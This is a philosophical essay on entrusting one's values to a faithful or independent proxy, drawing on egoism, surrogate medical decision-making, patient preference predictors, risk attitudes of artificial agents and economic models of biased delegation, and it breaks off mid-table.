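# Choosing a Proxy to Pursue One's Values

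## What it means to give one's values to a proxy

People who care about how things turn out can act on that concern themselves or appoint someone else to do so. Company boards appoint chief executives, people writing wills appoint executors, and patients name relatives to decide for them if they become unable to. The person who hands over the task is the delegator, and the individual or group that takes it on is the proxy. Philosophers have written at length about related subjects, including surrogate decisions in medicine, the responsibility of agents who act in another's name, and egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own good. Few have asked directly whether it makes sense to entrust one's values to somebody else, so anyone answering that question has to draw on those debates and extend them.

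Mara has a fund of 100 units of money. Above all she wants less suffering in the world, and she would also like a comfortable old age. She can spend the fund herself, or she can give it to a trustee and either instruct him to carry out her wishes or let him follow his own judgement. She can also give it to a group, such as the board of a foundation, which might likewise follow her instructions or its own judgement.

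### Three arrangements

A *faithful proxy* must carry out the delegator's preferences, while an *independent proxy* is free to pursue its own. They differ in who sets the ends, so a faithful proxy can still have a lot of discretion over means. If Mara knows nothing about hospitals and lets the trustee pick one, he is still a faithful proxy as long as he picks the one he thinks will relieve the most suffering. He is an independent proxy if he is free to decide that a concert hall matters more.

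The law already supports some extremely faithful arrangements. Lam describes wills with conditions, such as a requirement that the testator's wife smoke at least five cigarettes a day, or that a school keep the donor's name even if it would otherwise go bankrupt. The state enforces such conditions on behalf of the dead, sometimes for decades, even when every living person they affect would prefer to drop them.

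In *Proxy Responsibility* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2026), Miguel Garcia-Godinez explains acting through others mainly in terms of authorisation. A principal authorises a proxy by transferring a power to act that the principal already has, and either party can be an individual or a group. Someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Similarly, Mara can hand over her fund, but not authority over other people that she never had. The proxy remains an agent with its own reasons. A company may announce a policy for commercial reasons, while its spokesperson makes the announcement because she accepted the job. Garcia-Godinez uses "proxy" more narrowly than people usually do. He distinguishes proxies from trustees and delegates, and his proxies have no general duty to serve the principal's best interests. Mara's trustee would therefore not count as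 a proxy in his sense, although his points about transferring power and about each party having its own reasons still seem to apply.

Mara could also keep the fund and adopt the trustee's preferences as her own aim. Before each payment, she would ask herself what he would want, and then do it. This involves no proxy: the trustee need not accept any task or even know what she is doing, and she can stop whenever she likes.

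The sentence "people can appoint proxies to pursue their own preferences" is ambiguous between these arrangements. "Their own" may refer to the people or to the proxies, and a quick reader may take it to mean that people should adopt the proxies' preferences. The differences are clearest with a trustee who cares only about his own comfort.

| Arrangement | Who controls the fund | Whose preferences set the aim | Where the 100 units go |
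| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful proxy | The trustee | Mara's | Mostly to relieving suffering, if he does the job |
| Independent proxy | The trustee | The trustee's | To his comfort |
| Mara adopts his preferences | Mara | The trustee's | To his comfort, and Mara does the buying |

Objections from egoism therefore affect each arrangement differently. If the trustee would come to care only about himself after long thought, Mara has a strong reason not to make him an independent proxy, but he might still serve her faithfully for a fee. If Mara is the one who would come to care only about herself, the problem is instead for a faithful proxy, who must decide whether to follow the instructions she gave or what she would want after long thought. And if egoism is objectively correct, Mara makes a mistake in adopting the trustee's preferences if doing so leaves her worse off, however admirable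 his preferences are.

### Preferences, values and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an individual or collective agent ranks X above Y. This differs from the claim that X is impersonally better than Y, which could be true even if nobody ranked X above Y.

"Values" is a looser word, and usually means the more basic concerns behind a person's rankings. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well abandon the preference, but she will still want healthy teeth as much as before. Mara could prefer one hospital to another because she believes that it treats more people in pain. A trustee who learns that the other hospital treats more of them and sends the money there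 goes against her preference but serves her value. Good instructions would specify in advance whether he should follow her preference or her value.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. According to the encyclopedia, some theorists identify it with material conditions, some with the satisfaction of wishes, and some with mental states such as happiness. Only the wish-based view relies on preferences in the ordinary sense. A known difficulty with this view is that people have preferences about other people, social justice and tradition as well as about themselves. If Mara's fund ends an epidemic after her death, her preference is satisfied, but it is doubtful that her life has gone any better. A more modest proposal treats preferences as evidence of welfare. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions the idea that people's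 preferences reliably indicate their own good when they judge that good well. This idea works best for preferences about one's own life, but Mara's strongest preference is about other people's lives.

Some definitions of egoism don't distinguish what a person wants from what is best for her. Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes an "egoistic principle" that directs an agent to maximise the satisfaction of "his own desires and interests". When Mara spends all 100 units on pain relief for strangers, she satisfies a desire of her own but probably sets back her interests. A trustee who had to do what is best for Mara would keep much of the fund for her old age, while one who had to do what she wants would give most of it away.

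A person's present preferences may also differ from their *reflective preferences*, the ones they would have after learning all the relevant facts and thinking long and carefully. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, "ideally considered preferences", which also requires that the person be calm and make no errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

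Reflective preferences are also distinct from later ones, because preferences can change with age, habit, hormones and even blood sugar without any thinking. Franklin-Hall raises a related problem about a person in the later stages of dementia, who may no longer care about things that used to matter to her. The problem is whether those who choose for her should follow her former values or her current perspective. Either could differ from what she would want after ideal deliberation, so "do what she wants" could refer to any of the three.

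### Shared aims and parallel aims

Whether a proxy's preferences can stand in for the delegator's depends heavily on their form. An *agent-neutral* aim is the same for everyone, while an *agent-relative* aim refers back to the person who has it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the difference with deception. If everyone aims to reduce deception in the world, they share a common aim. If each person aims not to deceive others himself, their aims differ, and a person might have to refrain from telling a lie that would prevent five lies by others.

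Thomas Nagel gave the distinction a formal statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains through the example of phoning a friend. Let *p* stand for any person and *A* for any event, such as the phone call. The reason to call could fall under either of two principles:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

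The condition after "if" in the first principle does not mention *p*, so the reason is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger would be just as good if it produced as much happiness. The condition in the second principle does mention *p*, so that reason is agent-relative. Philosophers have defined this distinction in several incompatible ways. Philip Pettit, for example, checks whether the full statement of the reason refers back to the person who has it, without appealing to a general principle. These definitions all classify simple aims like Mara's the same way.

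Two people *share* an aim if they want the same outcome. Their aims are *parallel* if each wants the same kind of thing for themselves. If Mara and the trustee both want less suffering in the world, they share an aim, and a unit he spends well does as much for her aim as one she spends well. If each wants a comfortable old age, their aims are parallel, and the 100 units that make him comfortable do nothing for her aim. The two cases are nearly opposite for someone choosing an independent proxy, even though an observer might say in both that Mara and the trustee have the same values.

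Two people can share an aim even if it is agent-relative for only one of them. Mara wants her own comfort, and a trustee who is fond of her may want Mara's comfort too. They would then want the same outcome, although only Mara's aim refers back to the person who has it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology*, drawing on work by James Dreier, distinguishes the egoist, who thinks each person should aim at their own well-being, from the egotist, who thinks everybody should aim at *his*. An egoist called Smith prefers that Smith do well if he is Smith, and that Jones do well if he is Jones. All egoists can share this preference and still pursue different outcomes. If Mara adopted the preferences of an egoist trustee, she would have to choose between copying the outcome he wants, by spending the fund on his comfort, and copying the form of his preference, by spending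 it on her own.

### Egoism and objective correctness

The word "egoism" covers one claim about motives and two claims about what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines them roughly as follows:

- According to *psychological egoism*, each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare.
- According to *ethical egoism*, a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises that person's self-interest.
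- According to *rational egoism*, a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises that person's self-interest, where the "ought" need not be a moral one.

"Egoism" on its own normally means the claim about what people ought to do. Parfit discusses a version he calls the self-interest theory, which he later rejects. It holds that anyone's most rational ultimate aim is to make their own life go as well for them as possible.

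All of these definitions depend on what counts as self-interest. The more plausible desire-based accounts count only self-regarding desires, such as a desire for one's own pleasure. If satisfying any preference counted, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others would be acting in his own interest, and psychological egoism would be trivially true. When only self-regarding desires count, Mara is plainly not an egoist, because what she wants most is not about her.

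A normative view is *objectively correct* if it is true regardless of what anyone believes, wants, or would want on reflection. Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* describes a contrasting position, subjectivism, on which a person's reasons come from their desires. Subjectivism differs from rational egoism because people can care about more than their own interests, and can also fail to care about those interests at all. For a subjectivist, Mara has good reason to relieve the suffering of strangers because she wants to. If rational egoism is objectively correct, she is making a mistake whenever relieving that suffering harms her interests more than it serves them, even if she wants to do it. Egoism could be correct in this sense even if nobody ever accepted it, or false even if everybody came to accept it after reflection.

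Parfit uses "objectively right" differently. He calls a medical treatment objectively right if it would in fact be best for the patient, and subjectively right if it is the most rational one to prescribe on the evidence. He notes that this distinction has nothing to do with whether moral theories can be objectively true. If Mara funds a well-regarded clinic and it burns down the next day, she did the wrong thing in Parfit's objective sense, even on a theory that fully endorses her aims.

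### Control, advice and belief

Mara can rely on the trustee without giving him control. If she asks him which hospital to fund and then writes the cheque herself, she has taken advice, which she was free to ignore. If she takes his word that one hospital relieves more pain, her beliefs have changed, but she still decides what to do about them. (Philosophers call it moral deference when someone takes another person's word on a moral question.) Delegation differs from both because it involves the transfer of power that Garcia-Godinez describes. Once the trustee holds the fund, he can make a payment that Mara would have refused.

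Mara might think the trustee wiser than she is and still keep the fund because she does not trust him with money. She might also hand it over without thinking him wiser about anything. Garcia-Godinez, following the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, says that people ordinarily act through a proxy because they lack the time, expertise or material resources. None of these reasons requires a view about who has the better values. So an argument that people should not defer to others on moral questions is not automatically an argument against appointing a proxy.

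### Can the proxy find out, and will it act?

Any proxy may fail to find out what it should pursue, or may know and not pursue it. Garcia-Godinez gives an example of each, although he uses them to settle who is liable for the damage. In the first, a company authorises a spokesperson to talk about a new product and later forbids her to disclose the price. She discloses it because she has not heard about the change. Her motives are fine, and better ones would not have prevented the mistake. In the second, a chief executive with authority to negotiate a supply contract accepts kickbacks to secure the deal, though nothing suggests that she misunderstood what the company wanted.

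A trustee acting as a faithful proxy has to learn Mara's preferences, and perhaps her reflective ones, but on some questions she may not have any. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, people's rankings are often incomplete. More thought would fill some gaps in exactly one way and could fill others in several ways. In other cases no amount of thought would help, as with a person who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Mara has never compared a year of severe pain for one person with a month of it for twelve, the trustee cannot simply look up her answer. He also needs a motive to act on whatever he finds. Because the preferences are hers and not his, that motive has to come from something else, such as a fee, affection, a sense of duty or fear of a lawsuit.

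With an independent proxy, Mara has to do much of the work of finding out, because she must judge the trustee's preferences before she gives him the money. The trustee has to know his own preferences, which is easier, though he may be no closer than she is to knowing what he would want on reflection. His motivation seems secure because he is pursuing what he wants, although people sometimes fail to act on their own aims through weakness of will. His aims may also change, so that a trustee who shares Mara's aim this year wants something else by the time he spends the last of the 100 units.

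## Proxies who carry out the delegator's preferences

Mara can give a faithful proxy only what she already has, but that includes moral permissions as well as money. Most people think she may keep part of the fund for a comfortable old age, even though strangers in pain need it more. A passer-by who gained control of the fund and spent it on Mara's comfort would need some other justification. It is not obvious whether Mara gives the trustee this moral permission along with her money when she appoints him.

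### Handing over a permission

Bazargan-Forward (2018, *Law and Philosophy*) argues that people can "vest" agent-relative permissions in a proxy. The argument begins with a case in which you and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or both of them. You have an agent-relative permission to save yourself. Now suppose you cannot move, and a woman on the bank has one rope, which will reach either you or the two strangers. If she has no special connection to you, she presumably ought to save the two. But if you can vest your permission in her, she may save you instead.

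The argument can run like this:

1. Each person may give extra weight to their own well-being, so a drowning person may save herself and not two strangers.
2. People who hold a right can often let someone else exercise it for them. A woman who may enter her own house can send a friend in to fetch her keys.
3. The permission to favour oneself is like those rights in the way that matters. It protects a choice that belongs to its holder, who can act on that choice herself or through someone else.
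4. So the holder can vest the permission in a proxy, who may then do for her what would otherwise be wrong.

Bazargan-Forward asserts the opening claim and the conclusion, and connects them by considering how rights work in general. The two middle steps reconstruct that connection. Bazargan-Forward also concludes that people have a right to vest their permissions in this way.

The main objection is that a person cannot transfer such a permission, because it refers to whoever has it. If every person *p* may favour *p*'s own welfare, then the woman on the bank may favour hers, but it does not follow that she may favour yours.

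This objection seems too quick, because *p* refers both to the person whose welfare gets extra weight and to the person who acts. These are usually the same person, but vesting would change who acts, while the extra weight would still go to you. Anyone who thinks they must always be the same person needs a reason beyond the fact that they usually are.

A better reason might come from asking why people have the permission. Perhaps they have it because it is too much to ask people to give up their own lives. The woman on the bank is not giving up hers, so on this account it is hard to see why she may let two people die. Or perhaps they have it because your life is yours to protect, in which case it should not matter who carries out the protecting. Suppose a patient may press a button that sends the only ambulance to her and not to two strangers. If she is paralysed and asks a nurse to press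 it, it would be odd if she lost the permission because of her paralysis. This case favours vesting, although many people will feel less sure that the nurse may press the button than that the patient may.

Even if vesting works, it gives the proxy a permission, not a duty. A lifeguard whose job is to save as many swimmers as possible may have to turn down the offer. Mara's trustee has no conflicting job, so he could set aside 30 units for her old age if she wanted him to. If vesting fails, a faithful proxy might have to be more altruistic with her money than she would have to be herself. This would matter most to delegators whose preferences are mostly about themselves.

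### Wills, divorces and life support

American courts have faced the related question of which decisions one person can make for another. Boni-Saenz (2013), in *Personal Delegations*, defines personal decisions, such as whether to marry, vote or travel, as those through which people exercise fundamental human capabilities. He concentrates on people whom illness or accident has left unable to make such decisions. Courts have historically refused to let anyone else make a will or seek a divorce for these people, on the grounds that these decisions are too personal, but have been much more willing to let others decide about their medical treatment.

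The case of Joe Garrett shows how small the difference can be between conveying someone's wishes and deciding for them. About a week before he died of lung cancer in 2000, Garrett signed a will and a power of attorney naming his brother Larry. A daughter who would get two percent of the assets challenged the will, arguing among other things that Larry had executed it. The Arkansas Court of Appeals held that nobody acting under a power of attorney can decide who gets another person's property at death. However, it upheld the will, because Garrett couldn't leave the hospital and Larry had only passed his wishes on to the lawyer. Larry couldn't have chosen the heirs himself, even if he had chosen exactly the ones Joe would have wanted.

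Donald Luster had Alzheimer's disease, and a Connecticut court had appointed two of his daughters as his guardians. When his wife filed for a legal separation, the daughters, who suspected her of financial and emotional abuse, counterclaimed for divorce on his behalf. The trial judge refused to allow it, calling the decision "intensely personal" and adding that nobody could know what Luster would have wanted. An appeals court reversed this ruling because it would have left potentially abusive situations unaddressed and Luster's interests unrepresented. The wife then appealed, but the state's supreme court dismissed the case over a missing brief.

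One of the trial judge's reasons is that nobody knows what Luster would have wanted, which a signed letter from him would largely resolve. The other is that divorce is too personal, and a letter would not change that.

Medical treatment casts doubt on the idea that being personal is what matters. Few decisions are more personal than whether to continue life support. Yet *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler 2007) credits two famous life-support cases, those of Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan, with helping to secure patients' right to refuse such treatment in advance. According to Boni-Saenz, every American state has a statute on health-care powers of attorney or an equivalent. For patients who have not appointed anybody, other statutes list who may decide, starting with the spouse and then more distant relatives.

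One possible explanation is that doctors have to do something with an unconscious patient, whereas a court can leave a marriage or an estate alone. Boni-Saenz rejects this sort of contrast. He argues that a ban on delegation "confuses nondelegation for nondecision". If nobody may seek a divorce for Luster, he stays married, which is also an outcome. Boni-Saenz concludes that personal decisions should generally be delegable once someone can no longer make them.

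He seems right that there is no neutral option, but that doesn't mean the proxy's choice will be better than the default. Luster's wife reasonably warned that guardians might seek divorces for money or out of spite. Boni-Saenz would address this by having people specify, while they still can, which decisions they want to delegate. Guardians with a conflict of interest would need a court's approval in advance, though he thinks judges should be deferential because they may not be well placed to review such personal matters.

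Under the old common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which is when many people need an agent most. Durable powers of attorney, which solved this problem by remaining valid after that point, date only from the 1950s.

Another limit comes from what the delegator wants, so no statute could remove it. A trustee can hire a companion for Mara's sister, but no proxy can fulfill Mara's wish to keep her sister company herself. Many of the things people want in a marriage or a friendship also require their own participation, which may be part of what judges have in mind when they call a decision personal. This limit doesn't apply to Mara's main preference, because she wants less suffering in the world, whoever brings it about.

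### Substituted judgement and best interests

Medical ethics has two main standards for people who decide on behalf of a patient. Under *substituted judgement*, they make the decision the patient would have made if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances and a moral claim that the right choice is the one that matches that decision. Under the *best-interests standard*, they choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that the patient's preferences are central to both standards.

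The standards can still conflict. Suppose Mara is unconscious, and an operation costing 60 of her 100 units would give her two more good years. She has always said she would rather the money went to people in severe pain. Substituted judgement favours refusing the operation, but her best interests may well favour having it. A faithful proxy has to follow substituted judgement, since his job is to do what she wants. He might reasonably fall back on her best interests when he has no idea what she would want.

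This fallback often doesn't help much. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that often no single treatment is medically superior. Which one is best for a patient depends on how she would trade off, say, a longer life against a more comfortable one. So someone applying the best-interests standard may have to guess her preferences anyway.

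Substituted judgement has its own problem when the patient's values have changed. Franklin-Hall, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, Ms. Bell makes a joke and changes the subject.

Philosophers disagree about whether Ms. Bell's old wish still affects what is good for her. Rebecca Dresser thinks a patient's interests depend on her current capacities, so a value she can no longer care about is irrelevant. Ronald Dworkin would rely on her former values once she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska would rely on them only much later, because she thinks someone with moderate dementia can still value things, and her present values should count as anyone else's would.

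Franklin-Hall proposes asking whether Ms. Bell could still understand what she used to value and why. If she could, giving the heirlooms away would show that she had changed her mind. If she couldn't, she would have lost the value without revising it, and it would still matter, along with the joy she now gets from giving. He is writing about well-being and doesn't claim to settle what her daughter should do. But his distinction seems useful to a faithful proxy, who otherwise has to treat every change in the delegator as either a new instruction or a malfunction.

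### How well surrogates know what patients want

Even with an agreed standard, the proxy has to know what the delegator would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical medical situations, then asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

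So the proxies were wrong about one time in three, on decisions that could involve life and death. They did no better when the patient had chosen them than when they were simply next of kin, and no better when they had already discussed the patient's wishes with the patient. These errors are more surprising from husbands, wives and children than they would be from strangers.

Surrogates are still more accurate than a coin, which would be right only 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. 50% is a very low standard, though. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who had never met any of them could be right 70% of the time by always predicting a refusal.

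Surrogates make these errors partly because they project their own wishes onto the patient. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) reports two studies, one with 60 college students predicting for a parent and another with 361 elderly outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. The students and surrogates predicted what the other person would want in end-of-life scenarios and stated what they would want for themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's.

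Projection can be accurate because people often resemble their relatives. In these studies, predictions that matched the surrogate's own wishes were right more often than predictions that departed from them. But projection is a weak method when the two people are not especially alike. Suppose again that 70% of people would refuse a treatment. A surrogate who projects onto a random stranger is right 58% of the time, because both would refuse in 49% of cases and both would accept in 9%. She would be right 70% of the time if she always predicted refusal.

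One possible remedy is for patients to write their wishes down. Ditto and colleagues tested this in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates. All the surrogates predicted the patient's preferences about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. A control group did this without help, while surrogates in the other four groups first read a directive the patient had filled in, about either specific scenarios or general values. In two of those four groups, they also discussed it with the patient. None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. Discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, which is slightly worrying because the predictions hadn't improved.

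Surrogates may be wrong partly because patients' preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A surrogate who perfectly remembered what a patient said last year could still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

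These results are bad news for Mara, but her trustee has some advantages over a surrogate in a hospital. He can ask her questions while she is well, show her what he has spent, and learn from her complaints. He also faces the same sort of decision repeatedly, while the surrogates in Ditto's trial made 36 predictions about illnesses most had probably never thought about. Still, the studies undermine the idea that affection, or one good conversation, is enough to make someone a reliable proxy.

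### Predicting preferences from data

If relatives often misjudge what a patient would want, a statistical model might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007, and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate how likely she was to want a particular treatment. People's answers correlate with characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education.

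Suppose that 1,000 people in the survey closely resemble the patient, and 740 of them would refuse resuscitation in her situation. The model gives a 74% probability that she would refuse too. If doctors therefore withheld resuscitation from all 1,000 in that situation, they would be right about 740 and wrong about 260.

Critics object that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy, even if it is accurate. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* puts the worry, medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not broad correlations with traits like race, age or social class. For example, a woman might refuse resuscitation because of her religious convictions, not because 74% of similar women would refuse it.

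Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised version, a large language model further trained on material written by or about the patient. They compare it to a "digital psychological twin". As of April 2026 they had not finished and tested a full prototype.

Starke and colleagues tested a simpler predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to build what they describe as the first predictor of this kind based on machine learning. Earp and colleagues quote its accuracy as up to 70.6%. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, the study concerned treatment after cardiac arrest, and the system did at least as well as the participants' relatives.

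That result is promising but modest. The 70.6% is the best figure, not a typical one, and it isn't directly comparable with the 68% in the 2006 review, which covered many more kinds of decision. Earp and colleagues also point to a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values. They put its accuracy at about 85%, but it is unknown whether this would carry over to decisions about life support.

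Predictors are also hard to check on the patients who need them. Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction was right, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her preferences. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors with hypothetical scenarios on people who can still make their own decisions, as in the studies of surrogates. They accept that language models can give different answers when someone rewords the question, but note that humans do too.

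Personalisation answers only part of the objection from autonomy. The prediction would be based on facts about this patient, but those facts need not be her reasons. If a model relies on the fact that people who write short emails tend to refuse ventilators, the length of her emails is no more her reason for refusing than her age is. Before Starke's team built its own predictor, Starke and Jox made a related criticism. They doubted that a model could understand a patient's personal reasoning the way someone who knows her story can. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means.

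The objection looks much weaker if the patient has agreed to the method. If Mara tells her trustee to use survey data whenever he is unsure, he respects her autonomy by using it. Ballantyne and Style have suggested going further and using a personalised predictor to draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it, so that the finished document would express her own decision.

### Whose attitude to risk?

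A proxy that knows exactly which outcomes the delegator prefers may still not know which risks to take. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma discusses this problem for systems such as self-driving cars, which make decisions on people's behalf but are not morally responsible for those decisions. She calls these systems moral proxies and asks whether they should act for "low-level agents", such as the individual users who would otherwise have made each decision, or for "high-level agents", such as designers and regulators, who can settle many decisions at once.

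In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will save one person for certain at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral rescuer, who cares only about the average, would take it. Thoma thinks many people would choose to save the one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

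Standard decision theory can explain some caution of this kind. Someone may prefer a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 because the first £100 is more useful to her than the next £200. But this explanation doesn't work for the rescue centre if every life is equally valuable. Preferring the certain rescue then means being averse to risk as such. Designers of artificial agents usually rule out this kind of risk aversion without discussing it, because they build systems to maximise the expected value of the goals they specify.

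Now suppose someone has to set one policy for many such choices, with independent outcomes. Thoma considers a hundred choices, and the other rows below use the same arithmetic.

| Number of choices | Saved by always taking the sure option | Average saved by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | About 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | About 0.04% |

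Over a hundred choices, gambling does worse than the sure option only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which almost never happens. Thoma concludes that a high-level agent, who oversees all the rescues, would be unreasonable to insist on the sure option. So a proxy for that agent should gamble, while a proxy for an individual rescuer may need to take the sure option, even though each accident is the same.

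The number of choices needed for gambling to reliably come out ahead depends heavily on the odds. Thoma also mentions a version where the chance of saving three is only 34%, so that gambling saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred such choices, gambling would still do worse about 46% of the time, and it would need roughly 14,000 choices to come out ahead 95% of the time. The gambles also need to be independent. If a software fault makes them all fail together, repeating the gamble gives no protection.

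Thoma thinks both answers have drawbacks. Letting users set the attitude to risk respects reasonable disagreement, and users may feel responsible for what their machines do. But if they choose caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. Letting designers or regulators decide avoids those deaths, but it gives governments and companies control over choices that individuals used to make. She also argues that appealing to shared responsibility doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether to treat the choice as one gamble or as one of many.

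The same problem can arise with human proxies. Suppose Mara's trustee can relieve the pain of 100 patients for certain or take a 50% chance of relieving it for 300. If she would prefer certainty, a faithful proxy should choose it. If he doesn't know her attitude to risk, he could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle Thoma takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak.

A trust company that looks after a hundred funds like Mara's is in a different position, because it could almost certainly relieve more pain by gambling with all of them. Whether its clients should object depends on whether their aims are shared or parallel. If they all want less suffering in the world, even cautious clients have good reason to accept the gambles, because they care about the total. If each client wants a comfortable old age, they have reason to object, because about half of them will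 end up with nothing and the others' gains won't help them. The company could fix this by pooling the winnings, but it would need the clients' agreement.

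## Proxies who follow their own preferences

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament, and he promptly told them that he would not take instructions. In *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he said that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interests before his own, but should not give up his judgement or conscience to please them. According to the commentary in Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings*, Burke would have let the voters prevail if politics were only a contest of wills, but he thought it was a matter of reasoning, which a representative could do better with the knowledge available at the centre of government.

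Burke's representative is only partly independent, because he may reject his constituents' opinions but has to serve their interests. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a freer kind, the "gyroscopic" representative, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). Voters choose a gyroscopic representative because her own aims already match theirs, and then leave her to use her own judgement. The threat of losing her seat has little effect on what she does.

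In the more traditional "promissory" kind of representation, voters judge representatives by whether they keep their promises. That test doesn't suit a gyroscopic representative, who may have promised nothing. Mansbridge argues that other standards apply to gyroscopic representatives, but these concern the political system as a whole, not the relationship between one voter and one representative. Mara has one trustee and one fund, so she needs a more specific standard.

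Burke went against his constituents' wishes over trade with Ireland, and by 1780 they were so unhappy that he could not win and withdrew from the poll. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat, which he kept until 1794. An editor's note to the speech suggests that Burke may well have been right. Still, the voters could get rid of him, while Mara may have no way to recover money that her trustee has already spent.

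She might accept that risk because he knows things she doesn't, and because she can't write instructions for everything he might find out. He also needs no extra motive to act, since he is following his own preferences. If her preferences are the standard, a well-informed trustee who followed them perfectly would be even better. The independent trustee becomes attractive when she can't find a perfectly faithful one or can't tell whether she has.

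### When to hand over the decision

Suppose Mara is deciding how much to spend on a hospice. The right amount by her own values depends on how many patients it has and what they need, and she thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 units. The trustee used to work there and knows the right amount exactly. But he is fond of the hospice and would always like to spend 10 units more than that.

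Economists usually rescale such problems to run from 0 to 1, so 1 stands for 50 units here. They call the unknown right action the *state*, θ. The trustee's ideal action is θ + *b*, where *b* is his bias, here 0.2. Mara's loss is the squared distance between the right action and the action taken, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed a model of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission* to study advice from biased experts, and Dessein (2002) compared taking such advice with handing over the decision in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*.

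If Mara delegates, the trustee always overshoots by *b*, so her loss is *b*². If she decides alone, the best she can do is choose the midpoint, 1/2. Her expected loss is then the average of (θ − 1/2)² over all states from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is better if

*b*² < 1/12, that is, if *b* < 1/√12 ≈ 0.289.

With a bias of 0.2, her loss from delegating is 0.04, less than half her loss from deciding alone. With a bias of 0.4, the loss from delegating rises to 0.16, and she should keep the decision. In units of money, she should accept a trustee who overspends by up to about 14 units, which is surprisingly high given that the right amount averages only 25 units.

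It might seem better to ask the trustee for the right amount and write the cheque herself. But if she simply believed him, he would add 10 units to every figure. If she then subtracted 10, he would add 20, and so on. He can only be credible if he is vague. Suppose he says either "low", meaning that the state is below some cut-off *c*, or "high", meaning that it is above. Mara responds with the middle of the range he reports, which is *c*/2 or (1 + *c*)/2. He has no reason to lie as long as, when the state is exactly *c*, his ideal action *c* + *b* lies halfway between her two responses. Solving for the cut-off gives

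*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

At *b* = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.1, so the trustee says "low" if the right amount is under 5 units, and Mara spends 2.5. Otherwise he says "high" and she spends 27.5. Her expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061, which is lower than if she guessed but higher than if she let him decide. Finer reports are impossible at this level of bias, according to the general equation for cut-offs that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4*. At *b* = 0.4 the cut-off is negative, so the trustee's advice is worthless.

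| Bias *b* | Overspending, in units | Loss if the trustee decides | Loss if he only advises | Loss if Mara decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
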